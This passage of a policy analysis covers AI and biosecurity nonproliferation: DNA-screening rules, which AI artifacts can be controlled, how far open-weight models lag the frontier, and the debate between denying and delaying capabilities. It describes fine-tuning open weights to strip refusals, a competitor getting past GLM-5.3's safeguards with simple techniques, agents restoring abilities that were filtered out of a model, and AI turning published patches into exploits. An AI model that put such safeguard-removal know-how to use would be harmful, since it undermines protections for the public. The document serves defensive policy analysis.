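The Microsoft team also left its riskiest data and code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that checks the identity and purpose of anyone who requests them. *Science* accepted this arrangement, although it normally expects authors to share their data. The restriction had little downside because the few people who build screening software could still use the results.

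NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a different remedy, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which is an experimental method for putting a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA supplier could then recognise a marked design even if it resembled nothing in the database. But the mark helps only if the tool's developer adds it, and someone running an open tool could leave it out.

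### What the law requires

The United States has regulated DNA orders through research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life-science grants were supposed to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

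NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

1. Grant recipients have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
2. Suppliers have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
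3. A new benchtop machine has to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and tests suppliers and their software with simulated attacks.
5. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

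The third change matters because a laboratory with its own machine does not need to send orders to anyone. The change does not cover machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to buy these back but does not require it.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relayed reporting from *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

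The largest gap is that the law still lets private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money buy from suppliers that screen nothing. Bills in both chambers of Congress could change this, but none had become law as of early December 2026. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers.

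The firms concerned have shown unusually little opposition. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

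Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American law might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, without any treaty, because they want to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent will catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A determined buyer might still find a supplier that falls short, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are lax.

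### Narrow and general models compared

| Condition | Biological design models | General-purpose language models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Weak for training; partial for use, which needs DNA and a laboratory | Strong for training at the frontier, weak for running; the same laboratory needs for biology |
| Few holders | No: universities and companies in dozens of countries | Yes at the frontier |
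| Recognisability | Good for virus data already labelled, poor for requests and outputs | Partly: requests are in words, but honest and harmful ones look alike |
| No other source | No for published tools; partly for new ones that need unpublished data | Only until open-weight models catch up |
| Skill barrier | High, but perhaps falling | Low for getting an answer, high for laboratory work |
| Limited civilian demand | Mostly: users are specialists | No |
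| Acceptance | Good for DNA screening, poor for closing academic tools | Mixed: developers cooperate, but users object to blocks |
| Leak tolerance | Low: nobody can recall a published tool | Low for weights; a developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards |

In theory, biological design models are easier to restrict in two ways: fewer people want them, and using them takes more skill. General-purpose language models have fewer holders, which has mattered more so far. The American government could restrict Fable 5 by writing to one company, while a comparable order for biological tools would have to reach hundreds of research groups, many of them abroad, before they published. A biological design model is probably easier to restrict than a general-purpose one if its developer decides to do so before release, but few developers have made that decision.

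### When a general model operates the narrow ones

The skill barrier protects the public from open biological tools only while people have to operate the tools themselves, and AI agents can now do much of that work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that 2025 general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 already performed strongly on biological research tasks with the right software, and that agents can run biological programs and analyse data without help. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several biosecurity tests into one score, which has risen clearly over successive model generations. Some newer models score lower than older ones, but only because their developers made them refuse risky tasks.

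The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining AI agents with biological tools may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. A chat model can describe what a biologist might want to do but designs genomes poorly, while a biological design model can produce a sequence but cannot plan a project. An agent that uses both could let someone with modest training do design work that used to require a specialist. It might also carry out the retraining that restores a filtered model's abilities, which already costs very little and is limited mainly by the need for expertise.

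Someone using the agent still needs a laboratory. King and colleagues had to make and test about 300 designs to get 16 working viruses, and an agent on a computer could not have predicted which ones would work. The agent mainly affects the steps before laboratory work, so checks on DNA orders become more important as agents improve.

Hosted agents also give developers a way to restrict the use of tools they do not own. Anthropic can use its classifiers to stop Fable 5 from operating an open design model, even though nobody can withdraw the design model itself. To avoid such a block, a user would need an open-weight language model good enough to run the tools by itself.

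## The conditions compared across the artifacts

People who cannot get one artifact can often use another, so a comparison has to cover both how hard each artifact is to get and what people can use instead.

### The ratings from 2024

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI training and the resulting model on four properties. Detectability is how easily outsiders can notice that someone has or uses an item. Excludability is how easily its owner can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how easily officials can measure it, and supply chain concentration is how few producers it has.

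| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings for computing power have mostly held up. Researchers could estimate the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre from satellite images, and the same few companies still dominate chip production. But excludability looks weaker than it did in 2024. The American government claims that Moonshot bought banned Blackwell systems and rented computing time abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). If the claim is right, export controls can limit the total number of chips China gets but cannot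 reliably keep chips from a particular laboratory.

Officials can still count chips, but the amount of computing power used in training is now a less reliable measure of what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer can make a finished model more capable without extra training by having it reason for longer, or by having it write many answers and keeping the best. Current thresholds don't account for either method.

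Data has a single excludability rating, although general text is much harder to restrict than specialised datasets. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes that arms manufacturers often collect and label their own training data, which makes it easier to decide whether an export needs a licence. Controls on all widely useful data and models would seriously disrupt trade. A rating of "medium" is therefore about right for unpublished measurements of viruses but too high for web text.

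A "medium" rating for the concentration of algorithms now looks too high. OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted about four months, and Moonshot published K3's weights along with software for training large models.

The rating that has aged worst is the "high" concentration of trained models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open-weight release a closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because time had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 175 days behind at its release two days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about 4.4 months, using data on how long a task models can complete. Only a few companies have the very best model, but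 many more people can get one that is three to six months behind. (Laboratories may have had equally good private models earlier, so the true lag could be longer.)

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be smaller for a particular dangerous ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models were all close to OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, so the test may have been too easy to separate them.

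*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more broadly that policymakers favour controls on computing power because chips suit the existing export system, in which officials can inspect a chip and license its sale. Sastry and colleagues admitted that choosing to study deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of computing power, biased them towards finding computing power important. The criticism is a fair warning, because an input can be easy to control without being decisive. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones while using chips that are about four years behind. But the criticism does not make any other input easier to control.

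### The eight conditions

The eight conditions cover some things the 2024 ratings leave out, such as whether courts will accept a rule and what happens after a leak. The table below marks each condition "holds", "partly" or "fails", and one that mostly holds counts as "holds". The row for chips concerns a rival state that wants to train frontier models, and the row for elicited knowledge concerns biology.

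| Artifact | Physical bottleneck | Few holders | Recognis-ability | No other source | Skill barrier | Limited civilian demand | Acceptance | Leak tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | holds | holds | partly | holds | fails | fails | partly | holds |
| Guarded weights | partly | holds | holds | partly | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Hosted access | holds | holds | partly | partly | fails | fails | partly | holds |
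| Published weights | fails | fails | partly | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Algorithmic insights | partly | partly | fails | fails | partly | fails | partly | partly |
| General text | fails | fails | partly | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Specialised biological data | partly | holds | holds | partly | partly | holds | partly | partly |
| Elicited knowledge | partly | fails | fails | fails | partly | fails | partly | partly |
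| Biological design models | partly | fails | partly | partly | partly | holds | partly | fails |

Several of these marks are debatable. Chips get "holds" for few holders because few companies can make them, although dozens of dealers resell them. They get "partly" for acceptance because large companies mostly obey the rules and no court has struck the rules down, but Nvidia lobbies against them and smugglers ignore them.

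Guarded weights get "partly" for the physical bottleneck because the file is large, though a strict reader would give them "fails". Hosted access gets "holds" for both the physical bottleneck and leak tolerance, assuming nobody has stolen the weights.

Algorithmic insights have a physical bottleneck only if the method needs very large training runs. They also fail the recognisability condition, partly because of how export rules are written. According to SIPRI, these rules generally cover technology only if it is "required" for a controlled item to perform as it does, and basic machine-learning algorithms have too many other uses to meet that test. Even when a method is clearly covered, a company can send it abroad electronically, and investigators may need digital forensics to prove that it did.

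The row for biological data has no "fails", but its marks only describe how suitable the data are for restriction, because nobody has yet tried the proposed security tiers.

The marks for elicited knowledge would be better for nuclear weapons alone and worse for cyberattacks alone. Biological design models get "partly" under "no other source", but the many tools that are already public should get "fails".

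### One artifact in place of another

The table treats each artifact separately, but someone who wants a capability can choose among them. Published weights are the most complete substitute, because anyone who downloads them gets the results of the developer's chips, data and methods without needing any of the three for training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes them as a way for people without frontier computing power to share in its benefits.

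Better methods help a laboratory that is short of chips do more with the ones it has. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reported that K3's design was about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as that of its predecessor, K2. Moonshot also released FlashKDA, a program for one of the calculations K3 makes when it reads a prompt. On Nvidia's H20, the chip weakened for the Chinese market, FlashKDA ran 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the program Moonshot compared it with. These gains do not close the gap with American laboratories, which have far more computing power and can use the same published methods.

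*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on computing power would dramatically slow the discovery of new algorithms. Rivals can therefore keep looking for methods that need fewer chips even while a government restricts their chip supply.

Distillation replaces some data and research and helps developers move abilities into smaller models. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that abilities are quickly spreading to models that run on consumer devices, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

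Using more computing power while a model runs can also replace some training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to reach frontier abilities by doing this. But Barnett notes that if a model had to run on a very large scale to become dangerous, only large clusters might be able to run it that way. Chip controls could then matter again, even for a model that anyone can download.

### A group without chips for training

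If export controls keep a small group from buying or renting more than about a dozen advanced chips, the group cannot train a frontier model. A.X K2 uses about a third as many weights as Kimi K3 to process each word, yet *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the budget for the model's first stage of training as 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 70 days.

The group downloads Kimi K3 instead. The file is 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at more than four-bit precision. The download takes about a day and a half on a 100-megabit connection.

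AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its MI355X GPUs, each holding about 205 gigabytes of the weights. AMD sells these chips and made no claims about speed, but a user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on 16 Nvidia chips with about the same total memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Eight chips are enough to run a working copy, but serving many users takes more. The group could also use K3 without owning any chips by subscribing to Ollama, a company that runs the model on its own servers.

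If K3 refuses a request, the group can try fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning typically takes less than one per cent of the computing power used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One per cent of A.X K2's pre-training computing power would keep eight of the same GPUs busy for about 45 days. Fine-tuning K3 would need more memory than running it, so the group might have to rent extra chips briefly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after fine-tuning, and setting a lower danger threshold for it than for a closed model.

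The chip controls still prevent the group from building a successor to K3, so it has to wait for someone to publish a better model. They also prevent it from running hundreds of copies at once, which might matter for a large cyberattack. But if the group only wants an ability that K3 already has, the controls do almost nothing to stop it.

### Which conditions matter most

Few holders and no other source are the two conditions that best separate successful restrictions from failed ones. Chips, guarded weights, hosted access and specialised biological data are the only artifacts with at least three marks of "holds". All four have few holders, and none of the other five does. Guarded and published weights show the difference most clearly, because publication changes only how many people have the file. Controls on computers also worked when a handful of manufacturers made the machines, and weakened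 as sellers multiplied.

A government can enforce a rule on an artifact with few holders, but the rule has little effect if outsiders can develop the same thing, as DeepSeek did after o1. How long the restriction works depends on its tolerance for leaks, because a single theft can put guarded weights in the same category as published ones.

The skill barrier and civilian demand distinguish the cases less well. Chips, guarded weights and hosted access all fail the skill condition, and two of the three also fail the demand condition. Demand still affects whether a government is willing to keep a rule, as the encryption controls showed.

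These comparisons are only suggestive, since they rest on nine rows of judgements and the conditions overlap. An artifact with a physical bottleneck, such as chips, also tends to meet the conditions of few holders and leak tolerance, so one fact about an artifact can count in its favour under several conditions.

One strong condition can make up for several weak ones if it blocks a step that nobody can avoid. Nuclear secrets have leaked for decades, but every bomb still needs fissile material. A strong condition does much less when people can avoid the step it blocks. The chip supply is an excellent bottleneck for training, but the group in the example didn't need to train anything.

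Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of three barriers, independently of the others. If it has to pass all three, its chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If passing any one is enough, because it can steal a model, copy it or download a similar one, its chance is about 49 per cent. Adding a fourth barrier of the same strength in the first case would cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.16 per cent, while making one of the three barriers impassable in the second would only cut it from 49 to 36 per cent.

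An attacker can usually get a model by any one of several routes, but often has to complete several steps in succession to cause harm with it. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the other things an attacker needs may stay scarce even after models are no longer scarce. A government that fails to restrict a model may therefore still be able to stop a biological attack by restricting those other things, but this approach is much less likely to stop a cyberattack.

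## Denying a capability or delaying it

An attacker who cannot get a powerful model today can often download a similar one within a year. Governments can try to prevent this permanently, or accept that dangerous abilities will spread and use the time before that happens.

### Three positions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for lasting nonproliferation. They want to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their plan has three parts:

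1. Chip security. Sellers of high-end chips would need licences, and officials would track resales. A chip could also work out which country it is in from signal delays and lock itself if it should not be there.
2. Information security. Laboratories would guard their weights well enough to stop terrorists, and employees who want to release a model on principle.
3. AI security. Developers would use refusals, filters and identity checks, and the law would presume them partly responsible if somebody caused mass harm with their model.

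They do not expect to keep weights from China. They argue that security good enough to stop a superpower could take years to build and would drive away the many Chinese researchers who work in American laboratories. They worry more about developers publishing weights, and suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that nobody is ready for such attacks. But she thinks permanent denial would fail because the cost of any given capability keeps falling, and that governments would have to watch more and more people as it fell. She would rather use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a frontier model gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She supports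 limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prioritize resilience, which they define as society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, whatever tools the attackers use. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and consider it intrusive because a government serious about it would have to license models and restrict open weights. But they do not reject every restriction. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

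Toner's position is fairly close to Kapoor and Narayanan's. She has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, but she thinks Hendrycks and colleagues intend nonproliferation to be permanent.

### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Hendrycks and colleagues rely heavily on controlling chips. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing power makes better models, but not that a particular ability will always need the same amount.

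If a capability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C / r^t operations after t years. For example, if it takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold each year, it will take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, a 27-fold drop, and about 4.1 × 10^23 after five years, a 243-fold drop.

Threefold a year is the bottom of the range Barnett cited, which went up to sixtyfold. Older evidence fits the low end. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper.

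Some recent comparisons suggest a much faster fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability, too fast to be a believable trend. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored 147 on Epoch AI's capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January with 5.8 × 10^24, about 86 times fewer. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 3,000 times a year. However, Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, xAI may have used far more computing power than it needed, and Moonshot may have trained on the answers of better models.

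The current rate is therefore very uncertain. A rough central guess is 13 times a year, which is halfway between 3 and 60 on a logarithmic scale:

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | After five years | Time until eight H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 years |
| 13 times | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.7 years |

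(The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed, so that eight of them do about 10^23 operations in a year.)

The bottom row implies that after five years a single H100 could train the model in about five minutes, so the compute needed cannot keep falling sixtyfold a year for that long. But even under the central guess, it would take less than three years before someone with eight chips could train a model that now requires 10^26 operations. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, chip controls could keep the capability from such a person for about six years.

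Using a model gets cheaper too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking tasks. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Claude cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

All of this concerns how long an attacker would have to wait to train a model. If somebody else trains one and publishes the weights, the wait is much shorter.

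### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of the lag come from several kinds of test. Raschka and Epoch AI used general indexes of ability. The American testing centre CAISI (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on general ability and hacking, and AISI tested it on hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examines GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
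|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General index | The best models of early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

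Some of the differences come from task length. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI gave these simulations less weight than the short tasks because it had only a few of them.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, so Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag at release varies by model too. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1.

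Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag behind closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on questions like those in a public test, sometimes without meaning to. An attacker faces unfamiliar problems, so the lag on private benchmarks may be a better guide to the danger.

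CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's figures show the reverse. The measured lag seems to depend about as much on the choice of test as on the ability being tested.

An average can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading closed models were able to run code of their own choosing on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so on any. An open-weight model with strong abilities of this kind came out the next month.

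### When is a delay long enough?

A delay fully protects people only if it gains more time than defenders need. Toner suggests that a government or laboratory can gain time by postponing the day attackers get the capability, or researchers can gain it by predicting that day earlier so that defenders start sooner.

Defenders need time to find a weakness, prepare a remedy and get it to everyone at risk. A delay too short to finish this work still helps with software, since each repaired flaw is one fewer for attackers to use, but an unfinished vaccine doesn't protect anyone.

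#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to use such a delay in Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attack programs from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave the model first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

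Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Fasano and colleagues considered it about as strong as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, though Barry's longer estimate of the lag suggests that it may not match Mythos Preview in everything. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, still got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Users could also remove the safeguards from the published weights, so the delay can have done little more than give defenders a short warning.

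Glasswing's delay was long enough to find many flaws. It is less clear how much of the software became safer, because Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is for flaws found, not flaws repaired. Developers have to write and test each repair, and users then have to install it.

Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while, because they can study it to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes some of its repairs before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six recent releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A person only had to open a web page for the attacker to steal files and saved passwords. Repairing more flaws therefore gives attackers more such opportunities, unless defenders also shorten the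 time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of whether defenders had used the interval well. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures known as "Black October", including PHP2Shell, which affected the programming language behind many websites. Emergency teams were overstretched, but Lambert thought this looked like the system working, as more people and money went into repairs. He also noted a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considered the industry a poor indicator of new harm because of its long history of hacks. He expected the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

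Five months was probably enough for software companies that can find a flaw quickly and update their users' machines automatically, but not for many hospitals, schools and power companies, which run old systems and have few security staff. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan called Glasswing "important but insufficient" for much the same reason. They want governments to help poorly defended institutions test their own systems, and to pay outside experts who report flaws in them.

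#### Biological defences

Biological defences take much longer. Toner lists some that governments could work on during a buffer, including screening of DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. Governments can buy masks within months, but scientists have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which built on years of earlier research, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

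Rules can also be slow to take effect. The new American rules for DNA screening will not be fully in force until 29 months after the White House ordered them, about four times the longest lag in the table above.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Open-weight models may offer less protection in this area than closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

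A delay of four to seven months is therefore too short for most biological defences. Defenders have somewhat more time than this, because an attacker also needs time to do the laboratory work.

The case for lasting denial is thus stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries could agree not to publish models with expert-level virology skills because no government wants terrorists to have them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit biological weapons for similar reasons. But the countries would have to agree on what counts as expert-level. Models already beat most expert virologists on written questions, yet they gave novices no clear advantage in the central tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial. A ban based on written tests might cover many ordinary models, while one based on laboratory results would require slow and expensive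 trials before each release.

### Complacency, power and speed

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a country that relies on restriction will neglect its other defences, so the damage will be greater when the restrictions eventually fail. They think American officials are tempted to rely on restriction because the president can restrict a few companies on his own authority, whereas resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. In June 2026, intelligence leaders of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically increase cyber threats within months. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was holding up preparations.

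Restriction probably did not cause this neglect, since Kapoor and Narayanan themselves blame longstanding problems in American government. Under Glasswing, defenders used the restricted model during the delay, so a restriction can also help with some of the preparation. A delay is more likely to lead to complacency if nobody has decided what to do before it ends.

Restriction can also concentrate power. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to predicted harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did all three. Lutnick imposed it by letter before any known attack, and the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. Companies also gain power, as when Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software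 while everyone else had to wait.

Legislators can sometimes narrow such a measure. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

A temporary restriction also concentrates power less than a permanent one, because privileged access ends when the capability spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the danger by preferring liability to licences for AI models and by rejecting the idea that one country should have all the capable AI. But they also propose requiring chips to have regular authorisation to keep working, and whoever issues the authorisations could switch off lawful users' chips. To deny a fixed capability, the system would also have to cover smaller and smaller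 groups of chips as training gets cheaper.

The hardest objection to Toner's approach is that AI may improve too fast for anyone to adapt. She accepts this, and writes that she would not like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil.

It is not yet clear that the interval is disappearing. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, but Barry's estimate in October, which used a different method, was still 6–7 months. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year, but Mozilla also found that the gap reopens with each cycle of releases.

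Attackers gain more from each month of progress than they used to. The Decoder described a study by Lyptus Research that measured models' hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks they can complete. That time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could complete tasks roughly half as long. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it process five times as much text. If users can get a similar improvement from a model whose weights are already public, the delay gives defenders no extra time to prepare.

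Defenders can speed up some of their work with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and these tools became a normal part of defence because anyone could use them. Toner thinks defenders with a frontier model can sometimes protect against attackers with an older one. But a hospital still has to check that an update will not disable its equipment, and a vaccine still has to go through trials.

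Very rapid progress would also make lasting nonproliferation harder, because a given capability would become cheap even sooner. It would strengthen the case for slowing the development of frontier models, since slower development could let defenders prepare before anyone had the dangerous capability. Toner's objections to nonproliferation do not apply to slowing development.
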